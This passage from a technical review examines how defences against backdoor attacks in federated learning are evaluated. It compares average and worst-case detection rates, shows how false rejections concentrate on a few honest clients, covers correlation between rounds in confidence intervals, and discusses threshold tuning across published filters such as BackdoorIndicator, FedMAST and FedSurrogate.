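With no defence, the distributed attack succeeded 46.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 34.4% on CIFAR-100. On even data, these rates fell to 21.2% and 26.7%. The same attack succeeded more than 96% of the time on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A low success rate for the distributed attack is therefore much weaker evidence that a defence works on the two CIFAR datasets than on the simpler ones.

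SPMC's mean attack success rate on CIFAR-10 is 2.5 points below the undefended mean, and almost all of that difference comes from the distributed attack, where success was 38.9% instead of 46.4%. SPMC caught only 1% of the malicious updates in that run. On even data, the distributed attack succeeded more often with SPMC (31.8%) than without a defence (21.2%). Differences of this size may just be variation between training runs.

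With AlignIns as the defence, the distributed attack succeeded 1.0% of the time and the centralised attack 87.8%. Against the distributed attack, AlignIns caught only 35.0% of the malicious updates and wrongly rejected 42.2% of the honest ones, so the malicious share rose slightly, from 20% of all updates to about 22% of the accepted ones. Its detection rates against the centralised attack were almost the same (33.5% and 40.3%), so they can't explain the difference in attack success.

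AlignIns may have kept rejecting the same attacker, which would have kept the model from learning that attacker's piece of the trigger. Alternatively, the distributed attack on CIFAR-10 may sometimes fail even without a defence. Counting rejections for each attacker would test the first explanation, and repeating the undefended run with several random seeds would test the second.

Attack success without a defence can also be low because the model is weak, which makes defences look harmful. On one of its three network-intrusion datasets, *When Does Trust Help?* reports attack success of 33% without a defence and about 100% with every defence. The paper attributes the 33% to a weak classifier that had not learned its main task well, so the low figure is not evidence of robustness to the backdoor.

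The same paper varied the size of the trigger, meaning how far it shifts the measurements that describe a network connection. With a small trigger, the attack succeeded 40% of the time without a defence, 23% with FLTrust and 10% with RepGuard, the paper's own method. RepGuard compares how clients' models and a trusted reference model respond to clean data. With triggers at least four times as large, the success rate was close to 100% in all three cases. An average over trigger sizes would depend mostly on how many small triggers the experiment included, which succeeded less than half the time even without a defence.

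Results with and without a defence should come from the same experiment, rather than taking the latter from the paper that introduced the attack. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) reran published attacks in one common setting and found them less successful than reported. In vertical federated learning, participants hold different information about the same people, so the attacks differ from those discussed here, but applying a success rate from one setup to another is difficult for both.

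### Forty-eight attacks on one filter

Li and Dai tested BackdoorIndicator on CIFAR-10 against a much larger set of attacks, 48 in all, which combined four ways of training the malicious model with four triggers and three starting rounds. All used α = 0.2 and a single attacker per round.

Besides ordinary training and Neurotoxin, the attacks used PGD, which limits how far the malicious model can move, and Chameleon, which adjusts the model's internal features to make the backdoor last longer. The triggers were a small pattern of pixels, random noise blended into the picture, a natural feature (cars in front of striped walls) and rare, untypical images. Each table cell gives BackdoorIndicator's TPR, in per cent, for attacks starting at rounds 400, 800 and 1,200.

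| Training method | Pixel pattern | Blended noise | Natural feature | Rare images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95 / 95 / 99 | 64 / 72 / 84 | 72 / 90 / 86 | 64 / 79 / 73 |
| PGD | 78 / 88 / 94 | 81 / 67 / 89 | 91 / 74 / 75 | 52 / 65 / 65 |
| Neurotoxin | 57 / 96 / 90 | 44 / 70 / 78 | 72 / 76 / 72 | 77 / 50 / 82 |
| Chameleon | 74 / 76 / 82 | 53 / 65 / 69 | 17 / 60 / 64 | 28 / 56 / 78 |

The mean TPR is 72.4% and the mean FPR is 24.1%, but the lowest TPR is 16.8%, for Chameleon with the natural feature, starting at round 400. The FPR in that test was 24.6%, so the filter rejected a given honest client more often than the attacker. For Chameleon with rare images at the same starting round, the TPR was 28.0% and the FPR 27.5%, which is hardly better than rejecting clients at random.

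The table shows differences between attacks that the mean conceals. TPR averages 63.6% for attacks that start at round 400 and 80.0% for those that start at round 1,200. It averages 85.3% for the pixel pattern and 64.0% for rare images. Li and Dai describe pixel patterns as the most widely tested backdoors in federated learning. If they had tested only that trigger with ordinary training, the mean would have been 96.5%, and the filter would have looked nearly perfect.

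The attack with the lowest TPR was also the weakest of the 48 without a defence, with a success rate of 20.6%, which BackdoorIndicator reduced to 19.6%. The most successful attack against BackdoorIndicator was Neurotoxin with blended noise, starting at round 800. Its success rate was 34.2%, compared with 85.3% without a defence, even though the TPR for this attack was 70%, close to the mean. A report of the "worst case" therefore has to specify whether it means the lowest TPR or the highest attack success.

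Li and Dai write that BackdoorIndicator had the highest TPR and the lowest attack success under every setting. Their table supports this for TPR, but for attack success it holds in 45 of the 48 cases, and in all three exceptions the attack starts at round 400. In the case where BackdoorIndicator's TPR was lowest, attack success was 10.2% with FoolsGold, about half the rate with BackdoorIndicator, even though FoolsGold never caught the attacker.

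### Comparing the summaries

Each way of condensing the 48 results gives a different impression of the same filter.

| Summary of the 48 attacks | BackdoorIndicator | No defence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean TPR | 72.4% | 0% |
| Lowest TPR | 16.8% | 0% |
| Mean attack success | 15.3% | 63.5% |
| Highest attack success | 34.2% | 93.7% |
| Attacks kept below 20% success | 32 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Attacks kept below 10% success | 17 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
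| Attacks kept below 5% success | 7 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

BackdoorIndicator cut mean attack success by about three quarters, and the highest attack success against it is well below the undefended mean. It looks good on these measures but useless on its lowest true-positive rate. The share of attacks it stopped ranges from about one seventh to two thirds, depending on the threshold for counting an attack as stopped.

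Counting stopped attacks avoids averaging a complete success with a complete failure. The count describes FedGrad on CIFAR-10 quite accurately, as stopping two attacks out of three, but doesn't show which two. It can also mislead when an attack is close to the threshold. If the threshold is 20%, the Chameleon attack that fell from 20.6% to 19.6% counts as stopped, although the filter barely affected it. The count makes more sense if it excludes attacks that were already near the threshold without a defence.

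Abacha and colleagues set the threshold for a successful defence at 5% attack success. Snowball narrowly fails against the centralised attack on CIFAR-10, at 5.03%, and a count of failures treats that result the same as SPMC's 99.5%. Applying the threshold to a mean can hide a failure instead. On CIFAR-100, FoolsGold would pass with a mean attack success of 3.6%, even though the distributed attack succeeded 10.4% of the time, nearly a third of its success rate without a defence. The mean is low because the two stronger attacks almost never worked.

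All these questions can be answered from the full table, but it doesn't rank the defences, and with 48 attacks on six defences it would be hard to take in. A paper can print the full table and still give a short summary, such as the highest attack success and the undefended figure for the same attack. If it also gives the lowest TPR, it should include the FPR from the same run, because pairing that TPR with the mean FPR would describe a combination that nobody measured.

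Some settings add another average, over clients. Decentralised federated learning has no server, and each client combines its neighbours' models into its own. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) therefore reports the highest attack success among the honest clients. Its default setup has 20 clients, three of them malicious. If one of the 17 honest clients ended up with a fully backdoored model and the rest with clean ones, the mean attack success would be only 5.9%.

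### Does the attacker get to choose?

The best argument for averaging is that an operator may know what mix of attacks to expect. If a share $p_a$ of attackers uses attack *a*, the share of malicious updates that the filter catches (assuming each attacker sends equally many) is

$$\sum_a p_a\,\text{TPR}_a$$

For FedGrad on CIFAR-10, the weighted average is 100% minus 99 points times the share of attackers who use Neurotoxin. If that share is 5%, the filter catches about 95% of malicious updates, and its worst case of 1% greatly understates its performance. An operator facing many careless attackers who reuse old code might reasonably prefer such an average to a worst case. But the weights need evidence. A plain average assumes that each attack on the list is equally common, and the lists in these experiments are not surveys of what attackers do.

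The usual reply is that attackers choose their attack. Once FedGrad's results are public, anyone who wants to get past it will use Neurotoxin, and Neurotoxin's share in the formula will rise to 100%. The attacker may not need to know which defence the server runs. Whenever the server selects a malicious client, that client receives the current global model and can test whether its backdoor is working. If it isn't, the client can try another attack. An attacker with enough time and several methods to try will end up near the filter's worst case.

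González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) built this reasoning into *ByzFL*, a software library for testing defences. For each attack, the library records the highest accuracy the model reached during training, then reports the lowest of these values across attacks. González and colleagues argue that defences often do well against the threats they were designed for and badly against others, so the worst case allows a fairer comparison.

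Their attacks try to ruin the model's general accuracy, so the rule does not carry over directly to backdoors. The equivalent of the highest accuracy would be the lowest attack success during training, which may be its value before the attack began. For backdoors, it makes more sense to take the final or highest attack success for each attack, and then the maximum across attacks.

A defence's average score can be far higher than its worst-case score. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 image classifiers against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. These attacks alter the pictures shown to a trained model and do not affect its training. A model's score for an attack was its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a model trained specifically against that attack. The best average score was 67.8%, and the best worst-case score was 3.3%. The three models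 with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average.

A worst-case figure covers only the attacks that were tested. Li and Dai also tested an attacker who knows how BackdoorIndicator works and first trains on clean data to erase the server's planted backdoor. TPR fell to 53.0%, compared with 99.2% for the same trigger with ordinary training, which was one of the 48 standard attacks. Attack success averaged 39.1%, higher than for any of the 48. None of them had revealed this weakness. Limiting the length of updates at least partly repaired it, reducing attack success to 9.9%.

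FedSurrogate's FPR also depended on the attack. It stayed below 10% for the three attacks in the main comparison, but rose to 16.4% in a further test on CIFAR-10, in which the attacker poisoned only the layers most important to the backdoor. Abacha and colleagues state that FPR stays below 10% across all datasets and attack types, but this test is an exception. Attack success in the test was still only 1.1%, so the main harm was to honest clients wrongly flagged as malicious.

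Longer lists of attacks also make the worst case look worse, partly through chance. Suppose BackdoorIndicator's true TPR were the same for all 48 attacks, and each measurement varied with the standard deviation of 3.7 points that Li and Dai found in their repeated runs. The lowest of the 48 measurements would still be about eight points below the mean on average. The actual gap of 56 points is far too large for chance alone to explain, but chance might explain smaller gaps. The same filter will tend to have a lower worst case over 48 attacks than over three, so worst cases are comparable only when the lists of attacks match.

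## Who is wrongly rejected, and how much the rates vary by chance

FPR is an average over honest clients, and researchers rarely publish a rate for each one. In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) checked which honest clients their filter, FedMAST, rejected, and found that a handful accounted for a large part of the errors.

### The same few clients, round after round

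FedMAST takes 22 measurements of each update, such as its length, its direction and how the change is distributed over the network's layers. It compares them with those of the other updates in the round and with those of updates it accepted earlier, and it checks whether pairs of measurements that are normally correlated still are. FedMAST normally rejects an update that fails two of these three tests. A separate test checks each client for slow drift across rounds. If the round as a whole looks suspicious, the server combines the accepted updates by taking the median of each parameter instead of the average.

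The main experiments tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.9, all on the same partition, with 100 clients, ten per round, for 200 rounds. FPR across the six attacks was 13.5%. Five clients made up 6.5% of honest appearances but 33.2% of wrong rejections, and their FPR was 69.2%. FPR for the other honest clients works out at 9.6%, so the overall rate is not typical of either group.

Subramanian and colleagues then varied α, using an attack called LGA that aligns malicious updates with honest ones layer by layer.

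| Measure | Range over α = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 |
|---|---|
| Main-task accuracy | 95.6% to 95.9% |
| Attack success | 1.7% to 2.2% |
| FPR, all honest clients | 24.4% to 29.4% |
| FPR, the five worst-affected clients | 81.8% to 92.6% |

The last row shows that a few clients receive a large share of the false rejections, although the first three rows suggest that the filter works on uneven data with a moderate and fairly steady false-positive rate (FPR). At α = 0.3, the five clients had an FPR of 83.0%, compared with 19.0% for the rest. A client drawn 20 times would get about three updates into the model at the first rate and 16 at the second.

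Choosing the worst five clients after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Each client takes part in only about 20 of 200 rounds, so even if all honest clients had the same true FPR, the five with the highest observed rates would have a combined rate of roughly 45% to 50% by chance. The observed rates are far above that. False rejections were also concentrated in a few clients at all four values of α, each of which needs its own partition, so the pattern isn't due to one unusual partition.

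Subramanian and colleagues point out that accuracy hardly fell. In the α = 0.3 run, it was 95.74% before the attack and 95.26% in the final round. But this also means the model had learned nearly everything before the attack started (in round 20 of their main LGA run), so the test provides little evidence about what would happen if a filter kept the same clients out from the beginning.

### Sixteen honest clients

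A pooled FPR can hide a lot. Suppose a federation's 16 honest clients all take part in every round, and a filter wrongly rejects five of them each time. The FPR is 5/16, or 31.25%, which is about what FLAME scored in the tests by Abacha and colleagues, where its quota forced it to reject five honest clients per round.

In one version, the filter rejects five clients chosen at random each round. In the other, it always rejects clients 12 to 16, who hold all the training pictures of trucks. The table compares the two versions over 100 rounds.

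| | Different five each round | Same five each round |
|---|---|---|
| FPR over all honest clients | 31.25% | 31.25% |
| Highest FPR of any one client | about 40% | 100% |
| Clients shut out of more than half the rounds | 0 | 5 |
| Share of wrong rejections borne by the worst-affected five | about 36% | 100% |
| Rounds in which the model learns from truck pictures | practically all | none |

With random rejections, all five truck owners would be rejected together in only one round in 4,368. The model would train on fewer truck examples than it should but would still learn to recognise trucks, whereas in the second version it never trains on any.

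Main-task accuracy may hardly change. If trucks make up 1% of the test pictures, misclassifying all of them lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point, and Ye and colleagues allow a successful defence to lower it by up to three.

According to *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), a client that the server mistakes for an attacker may lose its reputation, its place in later projects and any payment for taking part, among other things. If a server banned every client it had rejected in more than half of the rounds, it would ban nobody in the first version and five honest clients in the second.

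### Which honest clients the filters reject

For a CIFAR-10 run at α = 0.3, *Coward* plots the average length of each honest client's updates against the number of times the client was wrongly suspected. Clients with longer and more variable updates were wrongly suspected more often. Some honest clients in that run had both a lot of data and a very lopsided mix of classes, while the attacker looked ordinary in both data size and class mix.

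*Coward*'s own filter also seems to wrongly reject certain honest clients more than others. A stricter threshold raised its FPR from about 1% to 13.9%. The paper attributes the rise to honest clients with severely skewed data, whose training erases more of the server's watermark.

However, skewed classes do not explain FedMAST's errors. The five worst-affected clients at α = 0.3 had a slightly more even mix of classes than the average client. Their most common class made up 43.3% of their data, compared with 45.9% overall.

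The two findings may still be compatible. *Coward* measures skew by the standard deviation of a client's class counts, which grows with the amount of data. A client with ten times as many pictures of every class gets a score ten times as high, although its mix of classes is the same. The real cause could therefore be dataset size, which also affects the length of an update. Subramanian and colleagues do not report how much data their five clients had.

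The honest clients also used different training settings, making one to three passes over the data with learning rates from 0.003 to 0.005. A client at the top of both ranges could change its model about five times as much as one at the bottom. If clients kept the same settings throughout, some might have looked suspicious whatever their data. Swapping settings between one of the clients most often wrongly rejected and an ordinary client, and then swapping their data, would show whether the settings or the data caused the false positives.

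### Figures that reveal the difference

The most direct remedy is to publish every honest client's FPR, sorted from lowest to highest, and how often each took part. With 100 clients, this fits in a small plot. Picking the worst cases afterwards exaggerates their FPR, so researchers could identify the five worst-affected clients in the first half of the rounds and report their FPR in the second half.

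A study can also define the group of interest in advance. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on a model's general accuracy, in a type of federated learning that gives more weight to clients the model serves badly. It reports how often a filter rejects the 20% of honest updates with the highest loss. Each attacked round had ten honest clients and four attackers, with α = 1.

H-nobs, a filter that removes the longest updates, rejected 35.0% of these high-loss updates on CIFAR-10 across seven attacks, and 90.7% under the attack where it rejected the largest share. If all four of its rejections under that attack fell on honest clients, its ordinary FPR was 40%, and the rate for the other eight honest clients was only 27%.

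Sun, Liu and colleagues report the share of malicious updates rejected alongside these figures. Another filter, BOBA, rejected only 0.3% of the high-loss updates, but it caught only 27.1% of the malicious ones. Their own filter, FUSE, rejected 0.2% of the high-loss updates and 98.7% of the malicious ones. It did less well on a dataset of news articles, where it rejected 9.7% of the high-loss updates overall and 68.0% under the worst attack.

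*RAB²-DEF* (2024) counts how many disadvantaged honest clients a filter discards in each round and reports the minimum, maximum and average. The maximum shows that an older filter in the comparison sometimes discarded all of them in a single round. The counts do not show whether the same clients were discarded each time.

Researchers should also break accuracy down by client and by class. Sun, Liu and colleagues report it for the 10% of clients with the lowest accuracy. Under the worst attack on CIFAR-10, that figure was 63.6% for FUSE, about ten points below its overall accuracy. Accuracy for each class would show the effect of the missing truck examples. In a simulation, researchers can also calculate what share of each class's training examples the filter let through, which would show the gap before training ends.

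Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, show why the breakdown by class matters. Their server took the median of the clients' updates without rejecting any, and the clients added strong noise to protect privacy. The overall F1 score was 0.74, but the system detected only 52.5% of one rare kind of network attack and 20% of another, computer worms. The researchers attribute these low rates mainly to the privacy noise. The 20% is uncertain because it represents one detection out of only five worm examples.

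### How precise is 248 out of 250?

Chance affects the larger tests as well. In one of Li and Dai's main tests, BackdoorIndicator caught 248 of 250 malicious updates, a TPR of 99.2%. A 95% confidence interval shows which true rates would be reasonably compatible with this result. The textbook formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 98.1% to 100.3%, which is impossible at the upper end. Wilson's interval works better near 0% and 100%. For an observed rate $\hat p$ among *m* updates, with *z* = 1.96, it is

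$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2m} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{m} + \dfrac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{m}}$$

This gives 97.1% to 99.8% for BackdoorIndicator. (For one worm in five, it gives 4% to 62%.)

The interval for BackdoorIndicator is too narrow because the formula assumes 250 independent trials. All 250 updates came from one attacker with one dataset, in one training run where each round starts from the result of the last. If this attacker's data happened to make its backdoor easy to spot, that affected all 250 updates. The interval describes what might happen if the same attacker sent more updates under the same conditions, but it doesn't cover a different attacker, which an operator would care about much more.

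If the outcomes of any two rounds in a run have correlation ρ, the *m* rounds are worth only

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, however long the attack lasts. In the extreme case, where a filter catches an attacker either always or never, 250 rounds provide a single observation. More attackers would help, but slowly. Even if a filter caught ten out of ten independent attackers, the 95% interval would reach down to about 70%.

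### What repeated runs show

Li and Dai also ran BackdoorIndicator five times in each of 13 configurations, with 100 attack rounds per run. If the rounds were independent, the standard deviation of TPR between runs would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{TPR}\,(1-\text{TPR})}{100}}$$

The table compares this with the observed spread in five of the configurations. These configurations differ in which images the server uses to make its planted backdoor, or in how long it trains on them.

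| Configuration | Mean TPR | Standard deviation observed | If rounds were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (800 images, 200 training steps) | 95.6% | 3.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 200 images | 88.6% | 10.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 500 images | 93.2% | 6.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Random noise instead of images | 90.0% | 7.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 10 training steps | 95.0% | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |

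In ten of the 13 configurations, the observed spread is larger than independent rounds would produce. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the exceptions are not surprising. On average, the variance is about 3.7 times the value expected for independent rounds, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.027 between rounds. At that correlation, 100 rounds give about as much information as 27 independent ones, and 250 rounds only about as much as 32.

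With 32 trials instead of 250, the interval for the TPR of 99.2% widens to between 88% and almost 100%. This correction is crude, but the wider interval includes the repeated runs' mean of 95.6% with default settings, which the original interval does not. The shorter attack in those runs could also explain part of the gap between 99.2% and 95.6%.

Even the wider interval may be too narrow. Li and Dai do not say whether each repeat used a new partition or a new attacker. If only the random seed for training changed, the spread does not reflect differences between attackers' data.

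The repeats also show that a difference between two averages can be due to chance. BackdoorIndicator's mean TPR was seven points lower with 200 images than with the default 800. With five runs each, the 95% interval is about ±5 points for 800 images and ±13 points for 200, so chance could easily account for the gap. One bad run may be responsible, since four runs at about 93% and one at about 70% would give roughly the published mean and standard deviation. Tests with 100 images had a mean TPR of 96.6%, which makes it even less likely that 200 was too few to catch attackers.

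FPR also varies more between runs than it would if decisions were independent. In the default configuration, each run contains 900 decisions about honest clients, so independent decisions would give a standard deviation of 1.4 points, but the observed figure was 3.6. Some honest clients may be much more likely to be rejected than others, or some runs may produce a model on which the filter works less well.

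It is therefore better to count each whole run as one observation. Sun, Liu and colleagues did this when they compared FUSE with FLTrust, taking the difference in worst-attack accuracy for each of five seeds. On CIFAR-10, FUSE's accuracy was 30.1 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 20.2 to 37.8. Five seeds are few for such an interval, but its width reflects differences between runs, not the number of rounds.

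### Misses that come in clusters

A filter with a high TPR can still fail completely in a few rounds. During the LGA attack at α = 0.9, three malicious clients took part in each of 181 rounds. FedMAST caught 92.3% of their updates and missed 42 of 543. Subramanian and colleagues report that it missed all three attackers in 2.76% of the rounds, or five rounds, which account for 15 of the 42 misses.

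If the misses were independent, the filter would miss all three attackers about once in 2,200 rounds. The clusters of misses may come from FedMAST's test for slow drift, which caught most LGA updates but cannot flag a client until it has appeared five times. In that case, the misses would mostly fall at the start of the attack, and a TPR measured later would be higher. When FedMAST was tested with and without its parts, the full filter's TPR against LGA was 99.7%, which gives this explanation some support.

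The filter rejected every attacker and accepted every honest client in only 17 of the 181 rounds. A low count is expected with an FPR of 23.75%, because a filter then has only about a 15% chance of accepting all seven honest clients in a round.

### Averaging over rounds

When the number of attackers varies, TPR also depends on how researchers combine the rounds. Pooling divides all the catches by all the malicious updates, so every update counts equally. The alternative is to calculate a TPR for each round and average those, which makes every round count equally:

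$$\text{pooled} = \frac{\sum_t TP_t}{\sum_t M_t}, \qquad \text{per round} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R}\frac{TP_t}{M_t}$$

Here $M_t$ is the number of malicious clients in round *t*, and *R* is the set of rounds with at least one. The two agree if $M_t$ is constant, as in most of Li and Dai's tests.

The rates can differ a lot when the server draws ten clients at random from 100, of which ten are malicious. In 100 typical rounds, about 33 have no attacker, 41 have one, 20 have two and six have three or more, which we count as exactly three for simplicity. Suppose a filter always catches a lone attacker, but catches only one of two attackers and none of three. Over these 100 rounds, it catches 61 of 99 malicious updates.

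| Way of combining the rounds | TPR |
|---|---|
| Pooled over all malicious updates | 61.6% |
| Average over the 67 rounds with an attacker | 76.1% |
| Average over all 100 rounds, counting empty rounds as 0% | 51.0% |
| Average over all 100 rounds, counting empty rounds as 100% | 84.0% |

The last two rows are mistakes, since TPR is undefined without an attacker. A program that returns 0 or 1 to avoid dividing by zero will produce one of them without any warning. The choice between the first two rows depends on the purpose. The pooled rate shows what share of malicious updates gets in. The per-round average looks better here because it gives little weight to the rounds with several attackers, where the filter does worst.

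FPR can be calculated for rounds without an attacker, but it may be quite different from the FPR in rounds with one. Against DBA, Subramanian and colleagues report an FPR of 4.2% for FedMAST over the whole run. FedMAST made no errors in 98.9% of the rounds with active attackers, so at most two of those rounds can have contained a wrong rejection. Most of the wrong rejections must therefore have happened while nobody was attacking. More rounds before the attack began would have raised the FPR for the whole run, even if the filter had behaved in the same way.

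## Thresholds and auxiliary data chosen for a defence

Most filters give each update a score and reject those above a threshold, so TPR and FPR both depend on the threshold chosen. Some filters also need auxiliary data, such as the images that BackdoorIndicator plants in the model. In a comparison of several defences, the person who chooses the thresholds and auxiliary data has usually designed one of the defences.

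### One point on a curve

If a filter rejects every update whose score *s* is above a threshold τ, then

$$\text{TPR}(\tau) = \text{share of malicious updates with } s>\tau, \qquad \text{FPR}(\tau) = \text{share of honest updates with } s>\tau$$

Lowering τ adds rejections, so both rates rise or stay the same. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible τ. It runs from 0% on both rates, where the filter rejects no clients, to 100% on both, where it rejects every client. A published pair of TPR and FPR is one point on this curve.

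Two filters can swap places along their curves, as in this made-up example.

| FPR | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A: TPR | 40% | 60% | 78% | 92% | 97% |
| Filter B: TPR | 65% | 75% | 80% | 84% | 87% |

Whether filter A or filter B is better depends on how many honest clients it is acceptable to reject. B catches 75% of malicious updates and A only 60% when both run at an FPR of 5%, but at 20% A catches 92% and B 84%. If a paper ran A at 20% and B at 5%, it would report TPRs of 92% and 75%, and A would look like the better detector even for a server that needs an FPR of 5%.

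The area under the curve is a common summary, but it can hide differences at low FPRs. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.92 for A and 0.89 for B, although B has the higher TPR at every FPR in the table up to 10%. *WaveDetect* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, warns that the area can obscure weaknesses at low FPRs, and also reports TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), another text-detection project, finds the threshold that gives each detector an FPR of 5% in each subject area, then reports the TPR at that threshold and how much it varies between areas or attacks. Researchers could compare client filters in the same way, using partitions in place of subject areas.

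Some results can't be ranked without a common FPR. In one of Li and Dai's tests, with α = 0.2 and an attacker's learning rate of 0.055, FLAME had a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 33.6%, while BackdoorIndicator had a TPR of 97.6% and an FPR of 21.2%. A lower threshold would have raised both of BackdoorIndicator's rates, perhaps enough for its TPR to match FLAME's, but Li and Dai do not report its results at other thresholds.

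Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested parts of their own filter, SURA, in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*. The server trains each client's model to do worse on ten clean images and rejects models whose loss rises unusually fast. Kim and colleagues compared three ways of measuring the rise, with thresholds set to give the same FPR, so a looser threshold can't explain the differences between them. TPR was 42%, 84% and 94%, and attack success was 82%, 29% and 0.8%, respectively.

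Drawing a full curve in federated learning takes many training runs. Every malicious update that gets through affects later scores, so each threshold needs its own run. Applying different thresholds to the saved scores of a single run ignores this effect. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) drew a curve from 30 settings for a detector of malicious servers. Doing the same for each of Li and Dai's 48 attacks would take 1,440 runs, so testing a handful of thresholds is more realistic.

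### How FedSurrogate's threshold was set

FedSurrogate first groups clients by the layers in which their updates disagree most, and treats everyone outside the largest group as a suspect. It then clears suspects whose score is at or below a cut-off, which is the smaller of a setting called ζ and the suspects' median score. Raising ζ can only clear more suspects, so it should lower both FPR and TPR. (The paper describes the score as high for honest clients, but the rule only makes sense if it is low for them.)

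Abacha and colleagues tried five values of ζ on CIFAR-10. FPR was 24.7% at ζ = 0.1, about 15% at 0.3 and 3.7% at 0.4. TPR was 99.8% at all three values and fell at 0.5. They chose 0.4 because it was the largest value that kept TPR at its maximum.

The threshold this rule selects can depend on a single update. Four attackers over 100 rounds send 400 malicious updates, so a TPR of 99.8% means the filter missed one. If it had missed one more at ζ = 0.4, the rule would have selected ζ = 0.3, with four times the FPR. Abacha and colleagues also calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines the counts of true and false positives and negatives. It was slightly higher at ζ = 0.5 than at ζ = 0.4 (0.924 against 0.915).

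The sweep's FPR of 3.7% does not match the main results for CIFAR-10, which are 9.1%, 5.2% and 8.3% for the three attacks. Its TPR equals the main result for the centralised attack, where FPR was 9.1%. Abacha and colleagues do not explain the difference, which may come from using separate training runs. If FedSurrogate's FPR varied between runs as much as BackdoorIndicator's did, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, a gap of 5.4 points between two runs would not be unusual. The sweep is still reasonable evidence that raising ζ lowers FPR, but the main table is a safer guide to how high FPR is.

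The median in the cut-off also limits how many suspects adjusting ζ can clear. FLAME left nine of the 20 clients outside the main cluster in these tests, and FedSurrogate uses the same minimum cluster size. If FedSurrogate also starts with nine suspects, at most five can score at or below the median (barring ties), so at least four remain flagged. The tests had exactly four attackers. With only one attacker, at least three honest clients would remain flagged whatever the value of ζ, giving an FPR of at least 15.8%.

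### Tuning on the test itself

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, examined 30 security papers and found at least three of ten common pitfalls in each. One pitfall is setting a threshold with the data used for the final score. Their example is a network intrusion detector whose designers pick a threshold from the test set's ROC curve. The same threshold may give quite different true-positive and false-positive rates on real traffic. They recommend tuning the threshold on separate validation data.

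Chance alone can make a tuned filter look better than it is. Suppose five thresholds all have the same true FPR, and measurements vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. On average, the lowest of the five measured FPRs will be about 4.2 points below the true value. A comparison is also unfair if only one defence is tuned. Abacha and colleagues report no similar sweep for the seven defences they compared with their own.

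FedSurrogate's results on the other datasets are somewhat reassuring. Its FPR was 1.1% to 1.2% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 2.3% to 7.9% on CIFAR-100, no worse than on CIFAR-10, where the sweep took place.

For client filtering, separate validation data means separate training runs, preferably with different partitions and attacks. Kim and colleagues set SURA's threshold at the score that 2% of honest updates exceeded in development runs without attackers. They kept it fixed in separate evaluation runs, where FPR was 1.65% and TPR was 95.2%. This method sets the threshold for a chosen FPR and can't tune it to a particular attack. An operator could use it too, but only with attack-free runs whose clients resemble the real ones.

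A threshold chosen carefully for one task may not suit another. Kim and colleagues developed SURA on CIFAR-100, where attack success averaged 0.5% over six attacks. It averaged 26.1% when they kept the same settings but switched to a different network and to CIFAR-10, with less uneven data. The threshold may not have caused the increase, because they kept all the other settings fixed too and do not report TPR or FPR for this test.

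Conditions can also change while a filter is in use. *Fine-grained TLS services classification with reject option* (2022), a study of encrypted internet traffic, set a threshold to give an FPR of 5%, but measured about 6.5% the following week. In federated learning, the global model changes every round, so drift is likely even if the clients' data stay the same.

### One threshold, several or none

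BackdoorIndicator's threshold for accuracy on the planted images is 95% on CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, but 85% on CIFAR-100. Li and Dai explain that the planted backdoor fades faster when there are more classes, which is a plausible reason for a lower threshold, but they do not say how they chose 85%. An operator with a new dataset would have to find a suitable threshold without knowing which clients are malicious.

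*Coward*'s filter uses a 5% threshold for all three datasets and rejects models that fall below it, so a higher threshold is stricter. *Coward* gives the following results for CIFAR-10.

| Threshold | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FPR | 1.3% | 2.6% | 8.6% | 12.0% | 13.9% |

These are five points on a curve, and 5% is a sensible choice among them. Using the same value everywhere leaves less room for tuning, and the good results on CIFAR-100 and EMNIST support this choice.

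However, the filter's FPR also depends on other settings, such as the label that the server teaches the model to give to watermarked images. *Coward* uses label 8 by default, and a supplementary test on CIFAR-10 tries all nine labels other than the attacker's target. FPR was 4.0% with label 8, the lowest of the nine, and 17.8% with label 9. The average was 9.1%. The default had a one in nine chance of being the best by luck, so this doesn't show that anyone selected it for its FPR. But an operator who picked a label at random should expect an FPR of about 9%.

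Some of the variation between labels may be noise, because tests across *Coward*'s tables that appear to use the same default settings give FPRs from 2.4% to 7.3%. That range covers the results for four of the nine labels, but not the highest results.

A filter can avoid a threshold by rejecting a fixed number of clients, but someone still has to choose that number. *SABRE-FL* (2025), a defence for federated learning of prompts, removes the *m* clients with the highest scores, where *m* is the assumed number of malicious clients. If *m* is correct, the filter rejects one honest client for every attacker it misses, and a perfect ranking gives a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0%. Detection would be worse if the number of attackers were unknown, and a server that always removed *m* clients would reject honest ones whenever nobody attacked.

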